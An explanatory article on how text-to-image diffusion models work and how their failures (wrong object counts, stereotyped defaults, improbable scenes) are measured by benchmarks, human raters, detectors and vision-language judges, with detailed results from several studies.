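# Failure modes of text-to-image diffusion models: wrong counts, stereotyped defaults and improbable scenes

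## How does a text-to-image diffusion model turn a prompt into a picture?

A text-to-image model produces a picture from a written prompt. Most of the models whose inner workings outside researchers have been able to study are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it in steps until a picture remains. Stable Diffusion, Google's Imagen and OpenAI's DALL·E 3 all work this way. Image generators are now an everyday tool. OpenAI said in *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026) that its image products make more than 3 billion pictures a week.

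Given the prompt "seven nurses and a clock at half past four on a table that floats upside down", a model might draw five nurses, or nine. It might make them all young women, although the prompt doesn't specify their sex or age. A stereotyped default is a feature like this, which is linked to a group or culture and which the model adds without being asked. The clock might show ten past ten, as clocks in advertisements do, and the table might stand on the floor. A prompt for a scene that contradicts ordinary experience or natural law, like the floating table, is called a counterfactual prompt. When models fail on one, they usually draw something more familiar. All three errors can arise at several points between the training pictures and the finished image.

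### Learning to predict noise

Much of the recipe behind these systems comes from Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*. Training needs a large stock of pictures. At each training step a program takes one picture $x_0$, draws an array $\epsilon$ of random numbers of the same size, picks a noise level $t$ between 1 and 1,000, and mixes picture and noise:

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

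The number $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from almost 1 at the lowest noise level to almost 0 at the highest. With Ho and colleagues' settings, the picture's weight in the mixture is about 0.28 at the halfway level, and the noise's weight is 0.96. At level 1,000 the picture's weight is about 0.006, and the mixture looks like static.

A neural network $\epsilon_\theta$ receives the mixture and the level, and outputs an estimate of the noise. Training adjusts the network's weights $\theta$ to make the squared error of that estimate small:

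$$L = \mathbb{E}_{t,x_0,\epsilon}\left[\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)\rVert^2\right]$$

Predicting the noise amounts to predicting the picture, because anyone who knows $x_t$ and $\epsilon$ can solve the mixing equation for $x_0$. Ho and colleagues first derived a longer loss that weights each noise level differently. Dropping those weights improved the pictures. On a standard set of small images, the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which measures how far a set of generated pictures lies from a set of real ones, fell from 13.51 to 3.17. They attribute the improvement to a shift in emphasis from nearly clean pictures to very noisy ones, where the task is harder.

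### From starting noise to a picture

Generation runs the other way. The sampler, the program that carries out the steps, draws a random array, the starting noise, which a number called the seed fixes. The network estimates the noise in the array, the sampler subtracts a small part of that estimate, and the cycle repeats at the next lower level:

$$x_{t-1} = \frac{x_t - k_t\,\hat\epsilon}{\sqrt{\alpha_t}} + \sigma_t z$$

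Here $\hat\epsilon$ is the network's estimate of the noise, $\alpha_t$ is the factor for a single step, and $\sigma_t z$ is a little fresh noise. The sampler subtracts the fraction $k_t = (1-\alpha_t)/\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}$ of the estimate, where $\bar\alpha_t$ is the product of the single-step factors up to step $t$.

Ho and colleagues used 1,000 steps. Many current samplers take a few dozen and add no fresh noise along the way, so the prompt and the starting noise completely determine the picture. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Same Layout, Different Count*, used this property to test five open models, holding the starting noise fixed and changing one thing at a time. In Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, with requests for twelve or more objects, they changed only the number in the prompt and compared small grey thumbnails of the pictures before and after. The thumbnails correlated at 0.70, compared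 with 0.10 with a new seed.

Much of a picture's composition is already present in the starting noise. The network was trained only on mixtures of a picture and noise, so it processes pure noise as if that also contained a picture. It treats a chance clump of brighter values on the left as a faint trace of something bright there, and each step strengthens it. The coarse layout forms early and the detail comes later.

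### A smaller space to work in

Running this loop on every pixel takes a lot of computation. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, pointed out that training the strongest pixel-based models often took hundreds of GPU days, and that drawing 50,000 samples took about five days on one high-end chip. Before training the diffusion model, they trained an encoder, which compresses a picture into a much smaller array called the latent, and a decoder, which turns a latent back into a picture that looks nearly the same. With a compression factor of eight, a picture 512 pixels wide becomes a grid 64 cells wide. The diffusion model adds and removes noise only in this grid, and the decoder then produces the pixels in a single pass.

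In a latent diffusion model such as Stable Diffusion, the compression stage discards fine texture that people barely notice, which leaves the diffusion model to learn what things are and how they fit together in a scene. Errors in counts, poses and the position of a clock's hands therefore arise mostly in the diffusion model. Imagen saves computation differently, by generating a 64 × 64 pixel picture and enlarging it with further networks. *Prompt-to-Prompt Image Editing with Cross Attention Control* (2022) notes that Imagen's composition and geometry are mostly settled in the small picture.

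### How the words get in

A text encoder turns the prompt into a sequence of vectors, roughly one for each word or part of a word. Designers usually use an encoder that is already trained, such as CLIP or T5. CLIP was trained on captioned pictures, while T5 is a language model trained on text alone, which is far more plentiful. *Photorealistic Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Deep Language Understanding* (2022), which introduced Imagen, explored both and found that a larger text encoder gives better pictures.

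Later designs have tended to use language models as text encoders. Of the five models Yue and Vance tested, SDXL uses only CLIP, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium uses CLIP and T5, and FLUX.1-dev uses T5 with one summary vector from CLIP. FLUX.2 [klein] uses the language model Qwen3, and Qwen-Image uses Qwen2.5-VL, a vision-language model, which accepts pictures as well as text. With any encoder, the image network receives only vectors, not the prompt itself, so a distinction the encoder blurs is hard to recover later.

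The vectors reach the picture through cross-attention. In the version of Rombach and colleagues, each location in the latent produces a query $Q$, and each word vector produces a key $K$ and a value $V$:

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

The product $QK^T$ scores how well each location matches each word, and a scaling factor based on $d$, the length of the vectors, keeps the scores in a reasonable range. The softmax turns each location's scores into weights that add up to one, and the location receives the weighted average of the word values. A location that is turning into a face will draw heavily on "nurses" and hardly at all on "clock".

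Plotting one word's cross-attention weights over all locations shows where that word affects the picture, and *Prompt-to-Prompt* includes such maps for single words at successive steps. In Stable Diffusion, according to *Attend-and-Excite* (2023), the cross-attention layers sit at four resolutions, from 64 cells across down to 8, and each follows a self-attention layer in which locations exchange information. Newer models such as Stable Diffusion 3.5 work in much the same way, but they use a transformer instead of a convolutional network and predict the direction from noise to picture instead of the noise itself.

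With the caption $y$, the encoder $\tau_\theta$ and the latent $z_t$ in place, the loss becomes

$$L = \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,\tau_\theta(y))\rVert^2\right]$$

This formula has no terms for objects, numbers or grammar. The word "seven" contributes a vector that blends into various locations, and no part of the network repeats a step seven times. There is also no rule that attaches "half past four" to the clock and "upside down" to the table. Researchers call matching each property to the right object attribute binding, and the model has to learn it from enough training captions where it matters.

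### A distribution of pictures, and what fills the gaps

The model learns a conditional distribution $p(x \mid y)$, which gives the probability of each possible picture $x$ for a text $y$. If the network's predictions were exact and the steps small enough, the pictures generated from a caption would have the same mixture of features as the training pictures with that caption. A feature found in 2% of those training pictures would appear in the pictures generated from about 2% of starting noises.

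The prediction that minimises the squared error is the average of all answers compatible with the input. At the highest noise levels the input carries almost no trace of any picture, so that average covers everything that went with similar words in training, weighted by frequency. A sampler's first steps therefore move towards the typical picture for the prompt, and a rare arrangement appears only if the starting noise or the text steers strongly enough towards it. This tendency to draw what the training pictures mostly looked like is called the learned prior.

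An underspecified prompt, one that leaves open something the picture must show, hands the decision to the prior. Let $a$ stand for the time on a clock in a prompt that mentions only "a clock". Then

$$p(x \mid y) = \sum_a p(a \mid y)\,p(x \mid a, y)$$

When the prompt gives no time, the model still needs probabilities $p(a \mid y)$ for the possible times, because a drawn clock has hands that must point somewhere. Those probabilities come only from the training data and any later tuning by the developer, so the model can have a default that nobody intended. The same holds for a nurse's sex or the country of an unnamed street.

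The training set may hold almost no pictures that match a counterfactual prompt, so the training loss barely constrains the model's output for it. The model has to piece the scene together from ordinary ones, such as tables standing on floors. Plain diffusion sampling also ends once the decoder has run after the last step, without checking the finished picture against the prompt, so a wrong count goes uncorrected.

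### Guidance

Samples drawn straight from the learned distribution tend to be mediocre, and the standard cure is classifier-free guidance, which Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, introduced. During training the program blanks out the condition (for a text-to-image model, the caption) at random. Blanking 10% or 20% of the time worked about equally well in their tests, and 50% worked worse. One network thus learns to predict noise both with a condition $c$ and without one. At each sampling step it does both, and the sampler combines the two predictions:

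$$\tilde\epsilon = (1+w)\,\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c) - w\,\epsilon_\theta(z_t)$$

Text-to-image work often uses an equivalent form with a scale $s = 1 + w$, as in *Implementing and Experimenting with Diffusion Models for Text-to-Image Generation* (2022):

$$\tilde\epsilon = \epsilon_\theta(z_t,\varnothing) + s\,\bigl(\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t,\varnothing)\bigr)$$

where $\varnothing$ is an empty caption. The bracket is the difference that the caption makes to the prediction, and guidance exaggerates it. A larger weight gives pictures that display more strongly whatever sets this caption apart from others, and that resemble one another more.

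In the ideal case, guidance samples pictures in proportion to $p(x \mid c)\,p(c \mid x)^w$, which favours pictures whose caption is easy to guess. Suppose, for example, that four in five pictures captioned "a nurse" show scrubs, and that among all pictures of people ordinary clothes are a hundred times as common as scrubs. A person in scrubs is then 400 times as likely to have the caption "a nurse" as a person in ordinary clothes, so guidance with $w = 1$ raises the odds of scrubs from 4 to 1 to 1,600 to 1. Ho and Salimans point out that a real network's predictions need not correspond to any actual classifier, so it does not follow the formula exactly, but their measurements clearly show the direction of the effect.

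Ho and Salimans tested guidance on models that take a class label instead of a sentence and generate 128 × 128 pictures. With 256 sampling steps, FID improved from 7.27 without guidance to 2.43 at $w = 0.3$, then worsened to 21.53 at $w = 4$. Over the same range, the Inception score, which is higher when a classifier recognises the pictures with confidence, kept rising, from 82 to 421. Strong guidance therefore yields very recognisable pictures that vary less than real ones. Ho and Salimans warned that this loss of variety could do harm where some part of the data is already underrepresented. Later work on pictures of people took up this concern.

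### Products that are no longer plain diffusion models

Many public image generators have moved away from this design. When OpenAI added image generation to GPT-4o in March 2025, it described DALL·E as a diffusion model and the new generator as an autoregressive one built into the chat model (OpenAI, 2025). An autoregressive generator produces a picture piece by piece, predicting each piece from the prompt and the pieces so far, much as a language model produces text. OpenAI trained it on the joint distribution of online images and text, according to *Introducing 4o Image Generation* (2025).

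Unified models both interpret and generate pictures within one architecture. *Does Understanding Inform Generation in Unified Multimodal Models?* (2025) sorts them by how they generate the picture. Chameleon and Janus are autoregressive, meaning they predict pieces of the image one after another. Transfusion and BAGEL process text and image in a single transformer but generate the image by diffusion. In OmniGen2 and Qwen-Image, a vision-language model processes the prompt and passes its internal vectors to a separate diffusion network. The category is loose, since Qwen-Image can also count as an ordinary diffusion model with an unusually capable text encoder. Instead of starting from noise, an autoregressive model introduces randomness as it samples each piece. It still learns a distribution of pictures given a text, so it too has to fill in whatever the prompt leaves open.

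Many products also use a language model to rewrite the user's prompt before the image model receives it, a step called prompt revision. In an example from OpenAI's developer documentation for its current image tool, the user asks for a "gray tabby cat hugging an otter with an orange scarf". The revised prompt puts the scarf on the otter, which the original wording left ambiguous, and makes both animals "cute and friendly", which the user had not requested. Some details that a plain diffusion model would fill in from its learned prior therefore come from the language model's tendencies instead.

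Some products also add a planning step. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (April 2026) describes a "thinking mode" that uses reasoning and tools such as web search, and an instant mode that does not. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s new image model reasons before it draws* reported that thinking mode works out the composition and the spatial relations between elements before generating any pixels. Experiments are needed to show how much this planning helps with counts and improbable scenes.

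OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, which covers the successor model of September 2026, describes the kinds of training data and the safety tests but not the architecture. Researchers who test a product like this measure the prompt rewriting, any planning and the image generator together, so they cannot tell from a correct count of seven nurses which of them produced it.

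## How are wrong pictures found and scored?

Researchers measure these failures with benchmarks, which combine a fixed set of prompts that might provoke a failure with a method for deciding whether each picture is right. The scorer can be a human rater, an object detector, a vision model that answers questions about the picture, or a VLM judge, which is a vision-language model that decides whether the picture matches its prompt. All four make mistakes, so a published failure rate depends partly on the scorer.

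### Human raters

Researchers check automatic methods against human labels. These labels are expensive, and how far people agree depends on the question. Counting is one of the less subjective tasks. In *Verifier Choice is a Benchmark Design Variable*, an audit of automatic counting judges, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) had two people independently label the same 280 pictures. The two agreed on whether the picture met the request in 94.6% of cases. Where both thought the objects countable, their counts matched 98.4% of the time. For pictures of traffic lights, agreement on whether the picture met the request fell to 86.4%, because the raters disagreed about which pictures were countable.

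Raters agree much less on matters of interpretation. *Whose Values Are Generated?* (2026) asked people which of two pictures expressed a value more strongly, and any two raters gave the same answer only 54% of the time. *Revisiting text-to-image evaluation with Gecko* (Wiles, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that conclusions about models can also change with the prompt set and with how researchers question the raters.

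Raw agreement can also flatter a scorer. If people accept 95% of a set of pictures, a program that accepts everything agrees with them 95% of the time. Researchers therefore often report Cohen's kappa,

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance. The program that accepts everything has a kappa of 0, and perfect agreement gives 1.

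### Object detectors and benchmark drift

An object detector outlines each thing it recognises in a picture and gives it a label and a confidence score. *GenEval* (Ghosh, Hajishirzi and Schmidt, 2023), a widely used benchmark, is built on one. Its 553 prompts fill templates such as "a photo of [number] [objects]" with 80 kinds of object and numbers from two to four. The detector checks which objects are present, how many there are and where they are, and a second model, CLIP, identifies their colours. A picture passes only if everything requested is right. For counting, *GenEval* ignores detections with confidence below 0.9, because the detector reported too many objects at the usual threshold of 0.3.

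GenEval's verdicts matched human raters' 83% of the time on 1,200 images, while the raters matched one another 88% of the time. Its detector sometimes merged overlapping objects of the same kind, and it did badly on clip art. The colour check made mistakes on objects with holes because the background showed through.

GenEval's scores have since become less consistent with human judgments. For *GenEval 2*, Kamath, Chang and colleagues (2025) collected 23,226 human labels for pictures from eight models. GenEval gave Stable Diffusion 2.1 a score of 44.8%, close to the human score of 42.5%. It gave Gemini 2.5 Flash Image 75.4%, while people gave it 93.1%. That gap of 17.7 points is large compared with the gains of two or three points that papers often report. The scoring program had stayed the same, but the newer pictures differed from those it could handle, which Kamath and colleagues call benchmark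 drift.

The drift also hid that the benchmark had become too easy. With prompt revision, people scored FLUX.1-dev, BAGEL, Qwen-Image and Gemini 2.5 Flash Image at 94.8% or more. *EPIC* (2026) found similar evidence using a VLM judge instead of people, with GPT-5.5 accepting 190 of 227 pictures that GenEval had marked wrong. A recent model's GenEval score therefore tends to overstate how often it fails.

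### Questions for a vision model

*TIFA* (2023) splits the checking into small questions. A language model turns the prompt into questions with known answers, such as how many pigs there are and what colour they are. A vision model answers them from the picture, and the score is the share of $N$ answers $\hat a_i$ that match the expected answers $a_i$:

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}[\hat a_i = a_i]$$

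The TIFA benchmark has about 4,000 prompts and 25,000 questions. VQAScore, a popular alternative, is the probability that a visual question-answering model assigns to "Yes" when given a single question, whether the image shows what the prompt describes.

Kamath and colleagues combined the two ideas for GenEval 2, which has 800 prompts with three to ten elements each. "Three pink pigs" has three elements, the number, the colour and the animal. In their method, Soft-TIFA, a vision model answers one question per element. The score is the geometric mean of the probabilities of the right answers, so a single missing element pulls the whole score down. Given one correct and one incorrect picture, Soft-TIFA scores the correct one higher about 94.5% of the time, against 92.4% for VQAScore and 91.6% for TIFA. Its accuracy also seemed to fall less than VQAScore's on image models released after the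 vision model that answered the questions.

Human raters found that the best model on GenEval 2, Qwen-Image with prompt revision, drew 85.3% of the elements correctly but got only 35.8% of the prompts entirely right, because small errors compound across a prompt. If each element independently had an 85.3% chance of being correct, about 38% of the pictures would be entirely right.

The question method has a weakness when it is used to check counts. Li and colleagues showed a vision model, Qwen3.5-27B, 1,140 pictures with countable objects and asked, for each of several candidate numbers, whether the picture contained exactly that many. The model answered 97.1% of the questions correctly, but it accepted the true number and rejected the others for only 90.4% of the pictures. When the objects were the drawer fronts of a dresser, it did so for 63.3% of the pictures.

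### VLM judges and the 27 failure modes of FineGRAIN

A VLM judge can assess almost any prompt, including ones about objects that no detector knows. To test image models and judges together, Hayes, Goldblum and colleagues (2025), in *FineGRAIN*, sorted user complaints into 27 failure modes and wrote 25 to 30 prompts for each, designed to make models fail. Five open models drew the pictures, and a person labelled each one as a success or a failure. The table gives the percentage of successes for some of the modes. (The paper's abstract lists SD3-Large among the models, but its results are for SDXL.)

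| Failure mode | FLUX.1-dev | SD 3.5 Large | SD 3.5 Medium | SD 3 Medium | SDXL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour binding | 93.3 | 96.7 | 93.3 | 96.7 | 40.0 |
| Spatial relations | 50.0 | 23.3 | 16.7 | 23.3 | 10.0 |
| Surreal scenes | 28.0 | 44.0 | 36.0 | 36.0 | 12.0 |
| Negation | 25.0 | 46.4 | 46.4 | 17.9 | 46.4 |
| Reversed relations | 6.7 | 6.7 | 3.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Counts | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
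| Average of all 27 | 51.0 | 40.1 | 30.6 | 24.3 | 21.1 |

A typical prompt for a reversed relation describes a unicorn riding a man. The zero scores for counting partly reflect how hard the prompts are. One specifies exactly two red apples and three yellow bananas on a circular plate. With about 30 prompts, a score of zero is also compatible with a true success rate of up to roughly 10%.

In FineGRAIN's automatic judge, a language model writes a question suited to the failure mode, a vision-language model answers it from the picture, and the language model compares the answer with the prompt. For counting, the question is how many of each object there are. Hayes and colleagues noticed that vision models were more likely to approve a picture when given its prompt.

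On prompts that at least one image model got right and at least one got wrong, this judge agreed with people 67.4% of the time, compared with 57.7% for VQAScore. The judge disagreed with people on more than half the pictures of surreal scenes. Hayes and colleagues suggest that such scenes are harder to label objectively, but they are also the closest category to the improbable requests that image models tend to fail. The judge did well on counting, but no model had passed any counting prompt, so a judge that rejected every picture would have done as well.

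Newer judges can do much better. In *KnowVis* (2026), strong models that worked through a checklist matched human labels 91% to 92% of the time, with kappas of 0.71 to 0.75. In *Search Beyond What Can Be Taught* (2026), scores from Gemini 3 Flash had a rank correlation of 0.87 with human scores, though agreement was weaker when the picture had to contain text.

VLM judges may also make the same errors. *Whose Values Are Generated?* found that they agreed with one another 74% of the time, more often than people did, but their majority verdict had a kappa of only 0.15 with the human majority. People called the two pictures about equal in 30 of 60 pairs, while the judges did so in only 5.

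Shared blind spots matter most when one VLM picks the pictures that another VLM scores. *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (2026) compared training an image model further with having the original model draw 16 pictures and a VLM pick the best. Three VLM judges, one from a different model family, accepted far more of the wrong pictures the VLM picked than of the wrong pictures from the trained model. As a result, the advantage for training was smaller in all three VLMs' scores than in people's.

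### How the choice of judge changes a ranking

Li and colleagues tested how changing only the judge affects a comparison between image models. They generated 6,240 pictures with Qwen-Image-2512 and FLUX.2-dev, and one of the researchers labelled every picture. The prompts covered seven things to count: cell phones, chairs, traffic lights, clover leaflets, dresser drawer fronts, power-strip sockets and turbine blades. A picture passed if its objects were clearly countable and matched the requested number, which was never more than six.

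Five open VLMs judged a balanced set of 2,280 of these pictures in four ways each, with or without worked examples and with or without the option to reject an uncountable picture. By the human labels, Qwen-Image-2512 passed 92.0% of the time and FLUX.2-dev 66.6%, a difference of 25.4 points. All 20 combinations of judge and method shrank that difference, by 7.5 to 25.0 points. In the worst case, Gemma 4 put the two models within half a point of each other, even though its errors offset each other enough to keep its overall pass rate less than 3 points from the human one.

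Many of the errors came from traffic lights. FLUX.2-dev often drew poles with several signal heads, and under the audit's rules only 15.6% of its traffic-light pictures were countable. Judges that counted the lights anyway passed many of these pictures, and the most lenient scored them 77 points above the human label. With clover, some judges failed many correct pictures. Even GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 matched the human count on only 59.9% and 57.0% of countable clover pictures.

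The layout of the judge's input mattered. With the same pictures and worked examples, Qwen3.5-9B reached a kappa of 0.33 when the example images came before all the text, and 0.76 to 0.81 when each image was next to its label.

Li and colleagues then added a third image model, Z-Image. People scored it above FLUX.2-dev, 71.3% to 66.6%, but Qwen3.5-4B scored it 3 to 6 points lower than FLUX.2-dev in all four ways of using the judge. The reversal depends on the traffic lights. Without them, both people and the judge put FLUX.2-dev ahead, so the comparison doesn't settle which model counts better in general. Li and colleagues recommend publishing every automatic score with the exact judge, its instructions and its measured effect on each comparison.

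### Judges that favour typical pictures

Some errors of automatic scorers run in the same direction as the failures they are supposed to detect. Roy, Bhatia and Eger (2026), in *Prototypicality Bias Reveals Blindspots in Multimodal Evaluation Metrics*, tested whether scorers favour pictures that look typical even when they contradict the prompt. For a prompt about an animal near a pond with exactly two bamboo stalks, one picture shows an unusual animal with the right number of stalks. The other shows a more typical animal and gets a detail such as the number wrong. A metric $M$ fails on the prompt $T$ if

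$$M(T, I_{\text{wrong}}) \ge M(T, I_{\text{right}})$$

CLIPScore, which measures the similarity between CLIP's representations of the text and the picture, failed in 71.6% of cases. PickScore, which was trained on people's preferences between pictures, failed in 70.2%. VQAScore and GPT-4o failed in more than 45% of cases, and GPT-5 in 24.1%. Human raters preferred the correct picture every time.

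A metric that ignored the wrong detail and had no bias towards typical animals would fail about half the time. The failure rates of 70% and above for CLIPScore and PickScore are therefore good evidence of such a bias, whereas the rates for VQAScore and GPT-4o could come from ignoring the wrong detail alone. The evidence is weakest for pictures of people, where the prompts ask for things that a picture can hardly show, such as an "uneducated person". On a scale from 0 to 1, human raters gave the supposedly correct pictures in that group an average of only 0.50, compared with 0.89 for animals.

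Such a bias would hide the errors discussed here. When a prompt asks for a table floating upside down and the model draws one standing on the floor, the error makes the picture more typical, so a scorer with this bias is more likely to accept it.

### Searching for prompts that fail

A benchmark can only find failures on the prompts it includes. *Discovering Failure Modes of Text-guided Diffusion Models via Adversarial Search* (Liu, Kortylewski and colleagues, 2023; presented at ICLR 2024) introduces SAGE, a system that searches for failing prompts automatically. It starts from a phrase such as "A photo of a cat", and a language model proposes words that could come next. SAGE then computes which change to the prompt's internal vectors would most reduce an image classifier's confidence that the picture contains a cat, and adds the proposed word closest to that change. It repeats this for up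 to ten words.

On Stable Diffusion 2.1, 59.8% of the searches ended in a readable prompt that people confirmed as failing, compared with 6.4% for a simpler search method. In one case, the model could usually draw "a cat and fish", but when "fighting" replaced "and", 97% of the pictures had no cat. GenEval could not have found this failure, because its templates contain no verbs.

SAGE also searched the starting noise and found arrays that looked statistically ordinary but led to distorted pictures, or to a plausible background without the requested object. In five fragile categories, Stable Diffusion 1.5 left out the object in 9.2% of randomly sampled pictures, even with the simplest prompt. A benchmark that generates only a few pictures per prompt can easily miss such failures.

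SAGE's search depends on its scorer as much as a benchmark does, and it checks only whether the named object is present. With ordinary classifiers, only 32.5% of the failures it found were real, and the rest were classifier errors. Adding a classifier trained on outlines raised the share to 77.5%. Because SAGE looks for prompts that fail, its success rate is also a poor guide to how often ordinary prompts fail. Estimating that rate requires prompts chosen without regard to the results.

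## How often do image generators draw the wrong number of objects?

The error rate depends mostly on the number in the prompt. Good recent models almost always draw the right number of chairs when asked for two, three or four, but they seldom draw exactly 15 of anything. Most studies report exact-match accuracy, the share of pictures that contain exactly the requested number of objects. If the prompt asks for 15 cats, a picture with 14 counts as a failure, just as a picture with three does.

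### Up to ten objects in 2024

Kajić, Wiles and colleagues (2024) ran an early large test of counting in *Evaluating Numerical Reasoning in Text-to-Image Models*. Their benchmark, GeckoNum, has 1,386 prompts, the simplest of which ask for one to ten objects, such as "7 kangaroos". They gave the prompts to twelve models from five families. Five people counted the objects in each picture without seeing the prompt, and the researchers used the most common answer as the count.

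DALL·E 3 did best, drawing the right number of objects in 45.2% of its pictures. Midjourney v6 scored 42.5%, Stable Diffusion 3 scored 40.0%, and the older Stable Diffusion 1.5 scored 20.3%. Random guessing would score 10%. On the simplest prompts, DALL·E 3's accuracy fell by 18 percentage points from one object to two, 9 from two to three, and 23 from three to four. That is a total of 50 points, so when asked for four objects it drew the right number at most half the time.

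All twelve models tended to draw too many objects. All except DALL·E 3 also sometimes drew too few or left the object out. The models had the most trouble with the quantity "no", and even DALL·E 3 consistently failed on "a cake with no candles".

Accuracy also changed with wording, even when the requested number stayed the same. For requests of one to four objects, ten of the twelve models did significantly better when the prompt spelled out the number than when it used a digit. Nine did better with common nouns than with rare ones, although that comparison used only about 40 nouns. Prompts that combined two or three kinds of object were harder on average than prompts with one. That may help explain the zero scores for counting in FineGRAIN, where one prompt asked for both apples and bananas.

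### Up to fifteen objects in 2025

Guo, Huo and colleagues (2025), in *Text-to-Image Diffusion Models Cannot Count, and Prompt Refinement Cannot Help*, raised the limit to 15 objects per image and tested 15 models, most of them commercial. The 525 prompts in their benchmark, T2ICountBench, follow one template, for example "Generate 13 chairs on a wooden floor in a watercolor style". The objects include fruit, people, animals, shapes, furniture and plants, set in a home, a natural landscape or a city. Five graduate students judged the pictures.

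Some of the 15 systems are not plain diffusion models, despite the paper's title. Guo and colleagues class Gemini 2.0 Flash as a multimodal model and also list the language models GLM-4 and Qwen2.5-Max, which presumably passed the prompt to a separate image generator.

Average accuracy ran from 25% for Recraft V3 to 43% for Google's Imagen 3. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 39%, DALL·E 3 30%, and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo 26%. These averages combine very different results:

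| Requested number | Accuracy of the 15 models |
|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | about 60% to 80% |
| 6 to 10 | about 10% to 30% |
| 11 to 15 | below 10% for 12 of the 15 models |

Only Imagen 3, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Hunyuan scored above 10% in the last group, and some models scored as low as 2%. An average like 43% therefore depends as much on the range of numbers tested as on the model. If Guo and colleagues had tested only counts up to five, every model would have looked fairly competent.

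The scoring was also generous. Each model drew four pictures per prompt, and the prompt passed if at least one of them was right. If every picture has the same chance $p$ of being right, the chance of a pass is

$$P(\text{pass}) = 1-(1-p)^4$$

A pass rate of 43% then corresponds to $p \approx 0.13$, so Imagen 3 would have drawn about one picture in eight correctly. Recraft V3's 25% corresponds to $p \approx 0.07$.

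Some prompts are harder than others, which raises the estimate. In the most extreme case, a model always succeeds on 43% of the prompts and always fails on the rest, so extra attempts make no difference and 43% of single pictures are right. The true figure for Imagen 3 lies somewhere between 13% and 43%. For example, if it always succeeds with one or two objects and the other thirteen numbers are equally hard, those thirteen would need a pass rate of 34% with the extra attempts, or about 10% per picture. The average over all the numbers would then be about 22% per picture.

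The students also agreed with each other less than one might expect, with a Fleiss' kappa (a version of Cohen's kappa for more than two raters) of 0.58. In the audit by Li and colleagues, which never asked for more than six objects, two raters reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.84 on whether a picture passed.

Accuracy also varied a good deal with the setting. In a plain style, the 15 models averaged 42% in home scenes and 21% in city scenes. Imagen 3 fell from 58% in home scenes to 16% in city scenes. FLUX 1.1 was among the weakest in home scenes but second best in city scenes, with 28%. When the prompt asked for eight trees, the models often drew extra trees in the background. Style made less difference, with averages of 42% for plain pictures, 38% for cartoons and 34% for watercolours.

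These details make benchmarks hard to compare. DALL·E 3 got 45.2% of single pictures right on GeckoNum, but passed only 30% of prompts on T2ICountBench, even though it had four attempts at each. T2ICountBench's higher object counts and busier scenes probably account for much of the difference.

### Up to a hundred objects

*NumBench* (Wadhwa, Vatsa and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger test, with 640,000 prompts that cover 1,600 kinds of object and every number from 1 to 100. Half of the prompts name one kind of object, and half name two, each with its own number. Half also specify a layout, such as a grid. Every prompt comes in a clean version and a modified one, which adds two or three words such as "blurry", "merged" or "cropped". The modified prompts are an odd test of counting, because even a person may not be able to count the objects in a picture if they are merged.

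Wadhwa and colleagues had millions of pictures to score, so they used three object detectors. The scoring program corrects the detectors' confidences using a separate set of 5,000 pictures, discards the weak detections, and adds up the confidences of the rest, so an object detected with confidence 0.8 counts as 0.8 of an object. It averages the three detectors' totals, divides the error by the requested number, and subtracts the result from 1. If a prompt asks for 20 raccoons and the average total is 15, the score is 0.75. For prompts with two kinds of object, the program averages the two fractional errors before subtracting from 1. The threshold for discarding a detection falls from 0.7 for requests of up to three objects to 0.3 for requests of ten or more, because detectors give lower confidences to objects in a crowd.

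Unlike exact-match accuracy, this score gives partial credit, so a model that always draws 15 raccoons instead of 20 could score 0.75 without getting any picture right. It also depends on the detectors' confidence, so a perfect picture scores only 0.8 if they find every object with confidence 0.8. The scores are more useful for showing how performance changes with the requested number than for estimating how often a user will get a wrong picture.

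The two general open models, SDXL and FLUX.2 [dev], scored as follows:

| Requested number | SDXL, one kind | FLUX.2 [dev], one kind | SDXL, two kinds | FLUX.2 [dev], two kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 25 | 0.553 | 0.560 | 0.445 | 0.450 |
| 26 to 50 | 0.360 | 0.367 | 0.271 | 0.278 |
| 51 to 75 | 0.222 | 0.231 | 0.125 | 0.131 |
| 76 to 100 | 0.076 | 0.081 | 0.038 | 0.040 |

SDXL, released in 2023, and FLUX.2, released in 2025, score within 0.01 of each other throughout. Two years of development may have done little to improve counting, or the score may hide a real difference because it averages over wide ranges of numbers and many prompts that ask for blurred or merged objects. CountGen and Bounded Attention, two methods that add spatial control to an existing model, did better with small numbers but also scored below 0.13 on prompts for more than 75 objects.

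Wadhwa and colleagues tested five commercial systems on a balanced subset of 3,200 prompts: OpenAI's image generation, Gemini, Sora, Midjourney and Grok. On prompts for one kind of object, the strongest system scored below 0.75 for numbers up to 25, and no system scored above 0.16 for numbers from 76 to 100. They collected the pictures between January 2025 and July 2026, and the services change without notice. The OpenAI pictures are from January and February 2025, when ChatGPT still used DALL·E 3. OpenAI has replaced its image model several times since then, so these results do not show how well its current one counts.

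The results for the largest numbers are also uncertain. Three people independently counted the objects in 14,400 of the pictures. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.82 for requests of up to 25 objects, 0.58 for 26 to 50, and 0.33 for 76 to 100. The correlation between the detectors' counts and the human counts was above 0.80 up to 50 objects but only about 0.40 in the top range. Wadhwa and colleagues therefore treat everything above 50 as a stress test. A score of 0.08 there strongly suggests that the picture is a mess, but it is not a reliable measure of how many objects the picture contains.

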